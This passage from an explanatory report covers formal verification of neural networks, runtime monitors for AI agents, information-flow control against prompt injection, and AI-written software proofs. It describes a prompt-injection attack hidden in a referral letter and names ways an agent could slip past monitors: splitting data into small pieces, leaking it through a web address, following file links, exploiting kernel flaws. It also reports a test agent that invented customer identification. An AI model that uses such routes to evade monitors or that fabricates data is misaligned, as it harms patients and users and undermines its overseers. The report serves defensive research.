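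The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The ViT networks have fewer than a thousandth of VGGNet16's weights, but they are transformers, the architecture behind language models. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers had already reduced the networks to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT tasks. But the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark might not reveal when a tool reports a false proof.

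Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to reduce accuracy. One of Kaulen's networks classifies 83.5% of unaltered images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Another network, which he trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classifies 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%.

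### Errors in the verifiers

Relying on a proof means trusting the verifier that produced it, and verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one penalty. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, largely because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. But if all the tools wrongly approve a network, the error may go unnoticed, so some benchmarks have known answers. One consists of networks built from logic puzzles, much like the networks in the proof by Katz and colleagues. Half of the puzzles have a solution.

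Another problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round nearly every result. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors in Reluplex but acknowledged that they could not guarantee soundness. In 2026 the competition's organisers checked counterexamples with fixed versions of the software, but they acknowledge that different software could still give a different verdict in borderline cases. They hope eventually to require tools to output checkable proofs, so that users need to trust only a small checker instead of the whole verifier.

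### Randomized smoothing

A different method works with any classifier that remains accurate on inputs with random noise, and does not require analysing the network's internal calculation. To classify an image x, the *smoothed* classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the original classifier on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class.

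Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most common class and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

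The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies.

Suppose σ is 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> is 0.99 and p<sub>B</sub> is 0.01. Since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is about −2.326,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The formula describes the worst case. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the noisy copies all move by r/σ standard deviations. At worst, this takes copies straight from the leading class to the runner-up. The leader's value of 2.326 then falls by r/σ, and the runner-up's value of −2.326 rises by the same amount. Both values reach zero at a distance of about 1.16, where each class has a probability of 0.5, so the leader stays ahead at any shorter distance.

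The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p<sub>A</sub> exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples, so their procedure gives what *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls probabilistic guarantees. For example, if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.9997. With σ at 0.5, the certified radius is then about 1.7. There is up to a 5% chance that an unlucky sample makes this radius too large. More samples can reduce this risk, but they increase the radius only slowly. A million copies with the same class would raise the radius to about 2.3.

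This use of statistics is much safer than testing a chatbot on sample prompts. The person who issues the certificate generates the noise, so the samples are independent and come from exactly the right distribution. The certificate also covers every image within the radius, including those an attacker chooses.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% for a radius of 0.5. This means that for 49% of the test images, the smoothed classifier gave the right answer and had a certificate that no change smaller than 0.5 would alter it. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. But 0.5 is a small distance. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. More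 noise can give a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Splitting takes a lot of computation partly because the tools use no information about what a network's parts do. If researchers worked out what the parts do, they might be able to prove more with less computation. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers with a single attention-only layer. They aimed to prove a lower limit on how often the models succeed at their task, which was to output the largest of K numbers.

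Suppose a list contains four numbers, each from 1 to 64, which gives 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof. If a researcher finds that attention selects the largest number and the rest of the model copies it to the output, a program could instead check how much more attention the model gives the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, and how reliably it copies each of the 64 numbers. These few thousand checks could prove that the model is right about every list in which one number is clearly larger than the rest.

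The shorter proof also gives a weaker result. If a list contains both 41 and 42, attention may weight 42 above 41 by too small a margin for the proof to work. The program must then count the list as a possible error, even if the model gets it right. So the model might be right 99.9% of the time, while the short proof establishes only that it is right at least 90% of the time. A more accurate explanation can shorten the proof without weakening the limit as much. A wrong explanation can make the limit too weak to be useful, but it can't make the limit false, because the program checks it against the actual weights.

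Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it. The main obstacle was the part of the model's behaviour that the explanation left out, which consisted of many small errors with no pattern. Suppose 100 such errors could each change the output by up to 0.01. If they are random, they will mostly cancel and change it by around 0.1 or less. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up to a change of 1. These allowances grow as errors pass from one part of the model to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case, but these would not be guarantees.

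*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to judge explanations of how a model works. It describes a program that takes the model's weights and any proposed explanation, and returns a worst-case limit on the model's performance. A tight limit indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof indicates that it is simple. This gives interpretability researchers a more objective test than whether an explanation sounds plausible. The method doesn't solve the problem of accumulating errors, and the original experiments left out components that most large transformers have, such as the feed-forward layers between attention steps.

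### The gap in scale

VGGNet16, with 138 million weights, was the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion, almost 1,300 times as many, and a model with a trillion weights is over 7,000 times as large as VGGNet16. Somebody may have verified larger networks outside the competition, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 preprint on methods for verifying large GPT models.

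The ratio of weights also understates the gap. The VGGNet16 results cover 18 sets of slightly altered images. A language model accepts far more varied inputs, and many that should be handled the same way share almost no words. It also runs once for each word or part of a word it writes, with its earlier output as part of the input, so a proof about a whole reply must cover many runs.

Randomized smoothing handles large networks better, because it only needs to run the network. But it relies on adding a little noise to each input, which is easy to do with the brightness of a pixel and has no direct equivalent for words. Researchers can instead add noise to the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but a certificate that covers small changes to those numbers doesn't automatically cover a user who rewrites the sentence.

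### Stability is not safety

Most of the image properties in the competition require that an answer stay the same when the input changes slightly. A model can meet this requirement and still be wrong or dangerous, and faster verifiers would not change that. A classifier that assigns every image to the same class meets it, as does a model that gives the same dangerous medical advice for every small variation of a question.

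Stability is popular partly because it is easy to define without describing a good answer. Verifiers in the competition also check other properties, such as whether a network keeps a simulated vehicle within safe limits or predicts power grid settings that would overload a line. Engineers can write these properties as formulas because the outputs are physical quantities, but nobody has a formula for a "harmful answer" in text. A list of forbidden words would miss most harmful answers and block many harmless ones.

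The safeNLP benchmark shows how much a proof about text can leave out. It has two small classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and one that recognises medical questions. To create a task, the designers take a sentence, produce variations with the same meaning, and use a language model to convert each into 30 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. They draw the smallest box that contains all these points, and the verifier must prove that the classifier classifies every point in the box correctly.

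α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks and found that the property held in 418 and failed in 662. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that a user can fool the classifier, because many points in the box may correspond to no sentence at all. A proof doesn't cover paraphrases whose points fall outside the box, and it takes for granted that the conversion into numbers preserves the meaning. The designers suggest that verified classifiers could screen messages before they reach a larger model. A chatbot could then reliably recognise a medical question and still give a dangerous answer to it.

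## Enforcing rules on actions at run time

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large model will output, but engineers can put a small program between the model and whatever it controls. This program, a runtime monitor, checks each action the model proposes and blocks any that break a rule. If engineers prove that the monitor blocks every action that breaks a given rule, that rule holds however badly the model behaves. The heater program already works this way. Its proof doesn't depend on where the requested setting comes from, so it would still hold if a language model sent the requests.

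A monitor may consist of a few hundred lines of ordinary code, which are far easier to reason about than billions of weights. Choosing its rule takes more thought. The monitor can enforce the heater's rule by checking whether each setting is in the range. A rule such as "never hit anything" also depends on what happens after the action. A fast car one metre from a wall has no safe action left, so the monitor must intervene earlier, while one still exists.

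### Backup controllers and shields

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a simple, verified controller with a high-performance one that is too complicated to verify. A switch lets the complicated controller run only while the simple one could still take over and keep the system safe.

In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, because a program that learns this way may try out dangerous actions. Their monitor, called a shield, relies on a simplified model of the surroundings to determine in advance which actions are safe. Suppose a robot uses one unit of battery per step, whether it moves or waits, and must never run out of power away from its charger. Its designers can calculate the shield like this:

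1. Mark every situation in which the battery is empty and the robot is away from the charger.
2. Mark every situation in which all available actions lead to a marked one. With one unit left, this covers every distance of two steps or more.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The marked situations are then those in which the charger is more steps away than the robot has units left.

The shield blocks any action that leads to a marked situation. A robot that is four steps away with five units may wait or return, but it may not move farther, because it would then be five steps away with four units. Every unmarked situation has at least one permitted action, since step 2 would otherwise have marked it. A robot that starts in an unmarked situation therefore stays safe whatever actions the learning program selects.

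### A braking example

Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) along a level road towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor can cut the engine at once, but the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car by 5 m/s². To stop, the car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration b, the stopping distance is

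s = vt + v<sup>2</sup> / (2b)

The monitor continually compares s with the distance to the obstacle, and overrides the network as soon as that distance falls to s. If the car starts farther away than s, it never hits the obstacle:

1. If the monitor never intervenes, the distance always stays above s, which is never negative, so the car does not reach the obstacle.
2. If the monitor intervenes, the obstacle is s metres away at that moment, and the car stops within s metres.

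The proof holds even if the network always requests full throttle. A real monitor that checks ten times a second would have to intervene slightly earlier, because the car travels two metres between checks.

On ice the brakes might slow the car at only 1 m/s². It would then need 10 + 200 = 210 metres to stop, but a monitor that still assumes 5 m/s² does not trigger the brakes until the obstacle is 50 metres away. The car covers 10 of those metres before the brakes act. Over the other 40 it slows only to √(400 − 80), or about 17.9 m/s, and hits the obstacle at 64 km/h. Both steps of the proof are still valid, but the guarantee no longer holds because the assumption about the brakes is false.

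The designers could assume that the road is always icy, but a car whose sensors detect obstacles up to 50 metres ahead could then never drive faster than about 34 km/h, even on a dry road. The designers could instead have the car measure the road's grip, but the grip sensor would then become part of the trusted base, as would the sensor that measures the distance to the obstacle. If another neural network estimates this distance from camera images, the guarantee still depends on a learned component.

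### Rules for software agents

A monitor for a language-model agent can inspect each tool call before the tool runs. It usually needs no backup controller because it can refuse the call. But refusing is not always safe. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the monitor blocks the payment into another, the money ends up in neither account.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such monitors. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

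```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer to someone outside the family, the agent must pause and ask the user.

Wang and colleagues tested rules of this kind on a simulated household robot, using dangerous instructions that covered ten types of hazard. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions for a given hazard. With rules it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. These are test results, not proofs, and the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. Each rule also relies on code that checks whether its condition holds. The rule against pouring water on a laptop, for example, uses a list of objects that may get wet, so it can fail if the list is wrong. When OpenAI's model o1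 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of risky programs in new cases and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof. The user states a rule in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a short Python program, called the policy, and a list of formal constraints. A verifier then tries to prove that the policy satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its work, possibly including the constraints. A later proof can therefore succeed because the constraints have become weaker. Once a proof succeeds, the policy checks each action the agent proposes.

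The proof covers only the step from constraints to policy. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user must check by hand whether the constraints express the intended rule. At run time, a language model reads what the agent is doing and extracts the values that the policy needs, such as an e-mail's recipients. In an example from VeriGuard's prompts, a request gives one recipient's name but no e-mail address for her, yet the extracted list includes one. If such a guess is wrong, the proved policy checks the wrong address.

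In tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks on an agent succeeded 52% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. Formal verification probably contributed little to this result, because when the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before formal verification was added. Asking a language model whether each action broke the rules also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed 40% of its tasks instead of 63%. Formal verification matters mainly for cases that the benchmark does not contain.

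### Tracking where data came from

The same action can be harmless or harmful depending on where its contents came from. Suppose the clinic asks its assistant to e-mail a patient's results to the surgeon named in a referral letter. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the letter for AI systems to send the results to a different address, an attack called prompt injection. A rule that allows the assistant to e-mail results to surgeons does not stop this attack, because the assistant may mistake the attacker's address for the surgeon's.

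CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates the instructions from the data:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the letter, extract the surgeon's address, fetch the results, send them.
2. Another language model, which cannot call any tools, reads the letter and extracts the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records the source of every value and who may see it, and passes these records on whenever it calculates one value from others.
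4. Before each tool call, the software compares the records with a policy. The clinic's policy might forbid sending private results to an address that came from an outside letter unless the user confirms it.

The hidden sentence cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the letter. It can still change the extracted address, but the software records that the address came from the letter and blocks sending the results there. The protection works even if neither model recognises the attack, provided that the policies and the software enforcing them are correct.

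Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks containing hidden instructions meant to divert the agent. They reported that it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers usually charge for. Someone must also write the policies it enforces.

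The general technique is called information-flow control. *SPA* (2026) describes its two main rules: sensitive data must not reach people without permission to see it, and untrusted data must not influence actions that require trusted input. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), keeps one sensitivity label and one trust label for everything its planning model has read. A single web page from a stranger can therefore lower the trust label for the whole session. FIDES must then block any action that requires trusted input, even if the page did not influence that action. FIDES can avoid some of these unnecessary blocks by hiding untrusted values from the planning model.

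More precise labels would help, but *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that it remains difficult to track which parts of a model's input affected its output. Its analysis of agent arrangements, which involved no actual language models, found that assigning sensitive tools to separate agents can reduce the loss of usefulness. *APPA* (2026), whose corresponding author works at the software company Archestra, reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected trials and task success between 64% and 91%. By the rule of three, the attack success rate in trials like these could still be about 0.2%. The paper also proves some properties of its design independently of the trials.

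### Proving the software that carries out actions

A monitor doesn't help if the software around it executes a blocked action anyway. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) therefore proves a property of the agent framework, the software that receives the model's chosen action and carries it out. Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and a small framework called PocketFlow. Their version of PocketFlow enforces three rules: the agent may read files only in one folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

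The proof treats the language model as a procedure that can return any action of the permitted types, in any order. It therefore covers a model of any ability and with any intentions. Moon and Varshney describe an ideal machine that never breaks the rules, and show that the framework always matches it:

1. At the start, neither the framework nor the ideal machine has done anything, so they match.
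2. Suppose they match after some number of actions, and the model returns another. If the action is permitted, the framework carries it out, and the ideal machine can do the same. If it is forbidden, the framework does nothing, which the ideal machine can also do. They still match.

Repeating step 2 extends the result to any sequence of actions. Dafny then translates the proved program into Python for actual use.

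The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through this framework. The trusted base also includes the three rules, Dafny, and a small piece of code that converts the model's text into an action, but it does not include the language model.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on which actions the framework offers. If an approved tool can run any command on the computer, the agent can use it to read files outside the permitted folder, and the proof shows little more than that the agent used an approved tool. PocketFlow's interface has only four types of action, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried larger frameworks with dozens.

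They also had language models write the specifications and proofs. For an agent that retrieves documents, the supplied template of safety rules did not match what the agent did, and one version of the specification left a record in the template empty. A rule such as "every recorded file lies in the permitted folder" was then true only because there were no recorded files. Dafny still accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three automatic quality checks. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

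### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Evaluators also need to know whether monitored agents still finish their tasks within the rules. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax*, using simulated airline and shop customers. Agents had to follow rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. In some runs, a language model checked each proposed action against the rules and explained any refusal to the agent, which could then try again.

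For one of the two models in the shop tasks, this verifier caught 94% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet almost no tasks ended successfully without a violation along the way:

| Agent and tasks | Finished, without verifier | Finished safely, without verifier | Finished, with verifier | Finished safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
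| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens when they had to plan and pass a verifier. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax. Dantas and colleagues, in their survey of 38 studies, use the same term for the gap between blocking unsafe steps and safely finishing tasks.

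The most common violation was inventing information. One customer was reluctant to give any personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's software accepted this as identification. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low scores to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes, but this agent had no verifier to block it. In the table, safe success was near zero without the verifier and slightly higher with it in three of the four rows, which does not support their summary that enforcement reduces safe success.

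The experiment shows that catching most violations is not enough to make a weak agent finish its work safely. The models had only 9 and 20 billion weights, and stronger ones may recover better from a refusal. The verifier was also far from a proved monitor, because it was a language model and the software let the last proposal through after three refusals in a row. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of the verifier with ordinary code that rejects any customer number or order number that did not appear earlier in the session. This rule is precise enough that its enforcement could be proved, and it would target the most common violation.

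Results also depend on what happens after a monitor detects a violation. In the VeriGuard tests, ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent finished no tasks. When the monitor only told the agent about the violation and asked for a new plan, the agent finished 62% of its tasks, but 12% of the attacks succeeded. Combining the warning with a block on the suspicious tool call stopped the attacks, and the agent finished 63% of its tasks. Another system, Agent-C, steers the model towards a permitted tool call while the model is still writing the call. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 84% to 100%, and its task success from 66% to 71%.

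In their survey, Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. It works even when an agent plans as it goes, whereas most proofs before execution need a fixed plan. But current monitors' guarantees cover only single actions or short sequences. The survey identifies five goals that no existing method meets together: soundness, completeness, scalability to long open-ended plans, semantic grounding (the formal rules mean what people intended) and preserved usefulness (the agent can still finish its tasks).

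This describes existing methods and does not prove that the goals are incompatible. The heater program meets all five goals for its one simple rule. The difficulty comes from rules about meaning and from plans with many steps. The evidence is also thin. The survey gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims it examines, including the one about the verifier tax.

### Harm that a monitor lets through

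An agent can do harm through a series of permitted steps. The clinic's assistant could send a whole private record in pieces of 39 characters without breaking the rule against copying 40. The clinic could also limit the total sent to each address, but two cooperating recipients could get around that rule too. A shield avoids some problems of this kind because its designers have worked out what each action can lead to. For the robot, they needed only two numbers, distance and battery. Nobody has a comparable model of everything an e-mail can lead to, although some researchers propose checking actions against much richer models of the world.

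Text can do harm by itself. If the assistant tells a patient to take twice the safe dose, the monitor allows the message because replying to a patient is a permitted action. The assistant could also persuade a nurse to send the record from her own account, which the monitor does not check. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee.

The boundary between the agent and the world can also have gaps. An agent that appears only to read a web page can send part of a patient's record to the site's owner by including it in the address it requests. A rule that restricts an agent to one folder fails if the folder contains a link to a file elsewhere and the monitor checks only the file's name.

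Even a monitor without such gaps depends on the software beneath it. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel of the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let programs gain privileges they should not have. An agent that exploits such a flaw could bypass a proved monitor, so a full guarantee also needs evidence about the operating system and the compiler.

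## Proving the software and hardware around the model

A runtime monitor runs on an operating system and a chip, which engineers build from parts with specified functions. They can therefore prove much more about these layers than about a trained model. For decades, such proofs took so much work that few teams attempted them. In 2026, language models began writing far more of them than human experts ever had. People still have the harder job of deciding what to prove and what to trust.

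### What a software proof involves

Suppose a mail program copies a message of n characters into a buffer, a stretch of memory with 100 places numbered from 0 to 99:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = message[i]
    i = i + 1
```

A message of 150 characters makes the program write past place 99, over whatever the computer stores next to the buffer. Attackers can use this error, called a buffer overflow, to take control of a program. Buffer overflows are memory-safety errors, a class that accounts for 70% of security vulnerabilities according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. Microsoft and Google have reported similar shares for some of their large products.

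To prove that the program never writes outside the buffer, we need a statement that is true each time the loop begins again, called a loop invariant. Here "i is at least 0" is enough:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because i is 0.
2. If it holds on one pass, it holds on the next, because the loop only adds 1.
3. The program writes to place i only if i is below n, so it writes only to places 0 to n − 1.

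These places lie inside the buffer if n is at most 100. Nothing in the program ensures that, so the proof fails at this step, which points to the bug. If the programmer adds a line that rejects messages longer than 100 characters, the proof covers every possible message. Real programs need thousands of invariants, many of them about how one part of memory relates to another, and finding them takes much of the effort.

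### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, which decides which program may use which memory and passes messages between programs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished the main proof in 2009. They specified what each request to the kernel should do, and proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. Moon and Varshney's proof about their agent framework has the same form. The theorem rules out crashes and buffer overflows in the kernel's C code. Later proofs showed that one program cannot read or change another's memory without permission, which is the separation that a sandbox for an AI agent needs.

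seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years, some of which went into tools that other projects could reuse. This works out at 23 lines of proof for every line of code, and 435 lines of verified code per person per year. At that rate the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines, would take almost 70,000 person-years.

The 2009 proof concerned C code, but a processor runs a compiler's translation of that code, which can contain errors. Xavier Leroy and colleagues addressed this problem with CompCert, a C compiler that they proved correct in Rocq. If CompCert translates a program, the machine code does only what the original program allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. In 2011 Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested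 compilers with random programs and found errors in every one, including CompCert, though CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. About six years of computing time spent on testing revealed no wrong translation by the verified parts.

Proofs also need upkeep. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for copying memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the latest version of the prover no longer accepted the proof. Ochem, who works for a company that sells verification tools, put off the repair for years because it would have taken several days, and eventually gave it to an AI agent. Larger efforts are also limited by staffing. In the first year of a programme to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust, contributors wrote 725 test set-ups for one checking tool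 and more than 50 proofs for another, almost all by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that manual work had by then reached its limit.

### Proofs written by language models

Language models suit this work because their mistakes do little damage. When a model writes a bad proof, the proof assistant rejects it and the model can try again, whereas a person has to catch the mistakes in a model's medical advice.

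Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked with Google to build Baldur, an early system of this kind. In Baldur, a language model wrote a whole proof, the proof assistant reported the first error, and the model used the report to revise the proof, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024). Together with another tool, Baldur succeeded in nearly 66% of cases. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* later found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project. By October 2026 an AI tool had verified the messaging service Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, according to Inc. Russia. Three specialists had previously spent five months on a similar task.

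Machine-checked proofs in mathematics can now be millions of lines long. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November and has about 17 million lines.

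Someone must specify how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it behaves that way, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*. Theorems such as Fermat's did not pose this difficulty, because mathematicians already agreed on what they say.

### The Anthropic and Theorem study

Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, found many specifications that programmers had already written in another form. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, all of them covered by OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by fuzzing.

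A fuzz test is a short program that passes a file of arbitrary bytes to one function of a library. A fuzzer runs it again and again on random or slightly altered files and reports any that cause a crash. The test says nothing about which files are acceptable, because no file should crash the library. The researchers could therefore turn each test into a theorem:

For every file f smaller than 64 MB, the program run on f exits normally.

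"Exits normally" means that there is no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion, which is a check that a programmer has written into the code. If a fuzz test asserts that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, the theorem covers that too. A fuzzer can never try all these files, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

The work on each test went roughly like this:

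1. A compiler turned the test and the library into one program for RISC-V, an open design for processors.
2. The researchers expressed the theorem as a property of that compiled program.
3. Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that has the final decision, checked it.
4. If Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a proof for the repaired version.

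The theorem is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler or rewrite old code in a language that is easier to verify.

Claude completed proofs for 239 of these entry points in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's, though human experts write shorter proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a typical proof at 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

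Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several:

- During decompression, a counter could fall below zero and cause the program to write outside its memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB and with more than 2 GB of working memory.
- A program read outside the permitted range if operations on open files came in a certain order.
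- libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, had a vulnerability, which OpenNET describes as one of the buffer overflows.
- A logic error let users get around a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder shows why attempting a proof can expose bugs that years of fuzzing miss. A fuzzer has little chance of producing a huge file with just the right contents, but a proof must cover every file below the limit and fails if any of them triggers a bug.

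Not crashing is a weak property, since an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it. Claude proved stronger properties in two smaller projects. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. A proof can only refer to a written description of that behaviour, so the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

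The 239 theorems cover only the library functions that the fuzz tests call. Each program includes all the code it needs in one file and runs a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. Server software usually runs many threads, which can interfere with one another in ways that the proofs do not consider. The proofs also use a fixed memory budget and a mathematical model of how Linux and the processor behave. They apply to RISC-V machine code, but most data centres use x86 or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different code. The proofs are therefore good evidence about the same library on an ordinary server, but they do not prove anything about it.

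Claude could not prove some of the targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. It is also publishing the components that readers have to trust and the proofs for programs that needed no repair, and has invited others to check all of this material. The company expects better models and reusable proofs to lower the cost considerably.

### Which parts of the AI infrastructure to prove

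AI developers depend on operating systems, sandboxes, network connections, compilers and chip firmware. They could not verify all of these soon, even at the new prices. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of the same name, in which the research organisation RAND examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

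In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most for AI security. The participants ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. They used the term for mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without authorisation. They ranked permission systems for agents third, hardware that protects a model's weights and data while it runs fourth, and research into generating more secure code fifth. A proof could strengthen any of these, so the ranking does not show that the participants thought little of proofs. One author co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents and could benefit from the paper's recommendations, as the paper discloses.

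Other researchers are testing the method on a small, important component, the WireGuard handshake. WireGuard is software for encrypted network connections, and its handshake is the exchange in which two computers identify each other and agree on keys. The Linux kernel's version has about 1,200 lines, which would take almost three person-years to verify at seL4's rate. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, funded by RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology, to do it in days or weeks with AI. Galois, a verification company, is using established tools in Rocq, while Math, Inc. is using newer tools in Lean. They aim to prove that the code follows the WireGuard protocol and is memory-safe. If they fail, they will document where the tools, the methods or the AI fell short. This test is more demanding than the one with fuzz tests, because the property includes what the code should do,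 and the code is already used in many private networks and industrial control systems.

Proofs can also show which model a company is running. An outside evaluator who tests a model cannot normally confirm that customers get the same one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that attaches to each reply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced it. The researchers tried it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computation per chip as running the model normally. FlashProve can handle such a large model because it proves only that the provider did the arithmetic for one reply with the right weights, not that the reply is harmless.

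### How the trusted base fails

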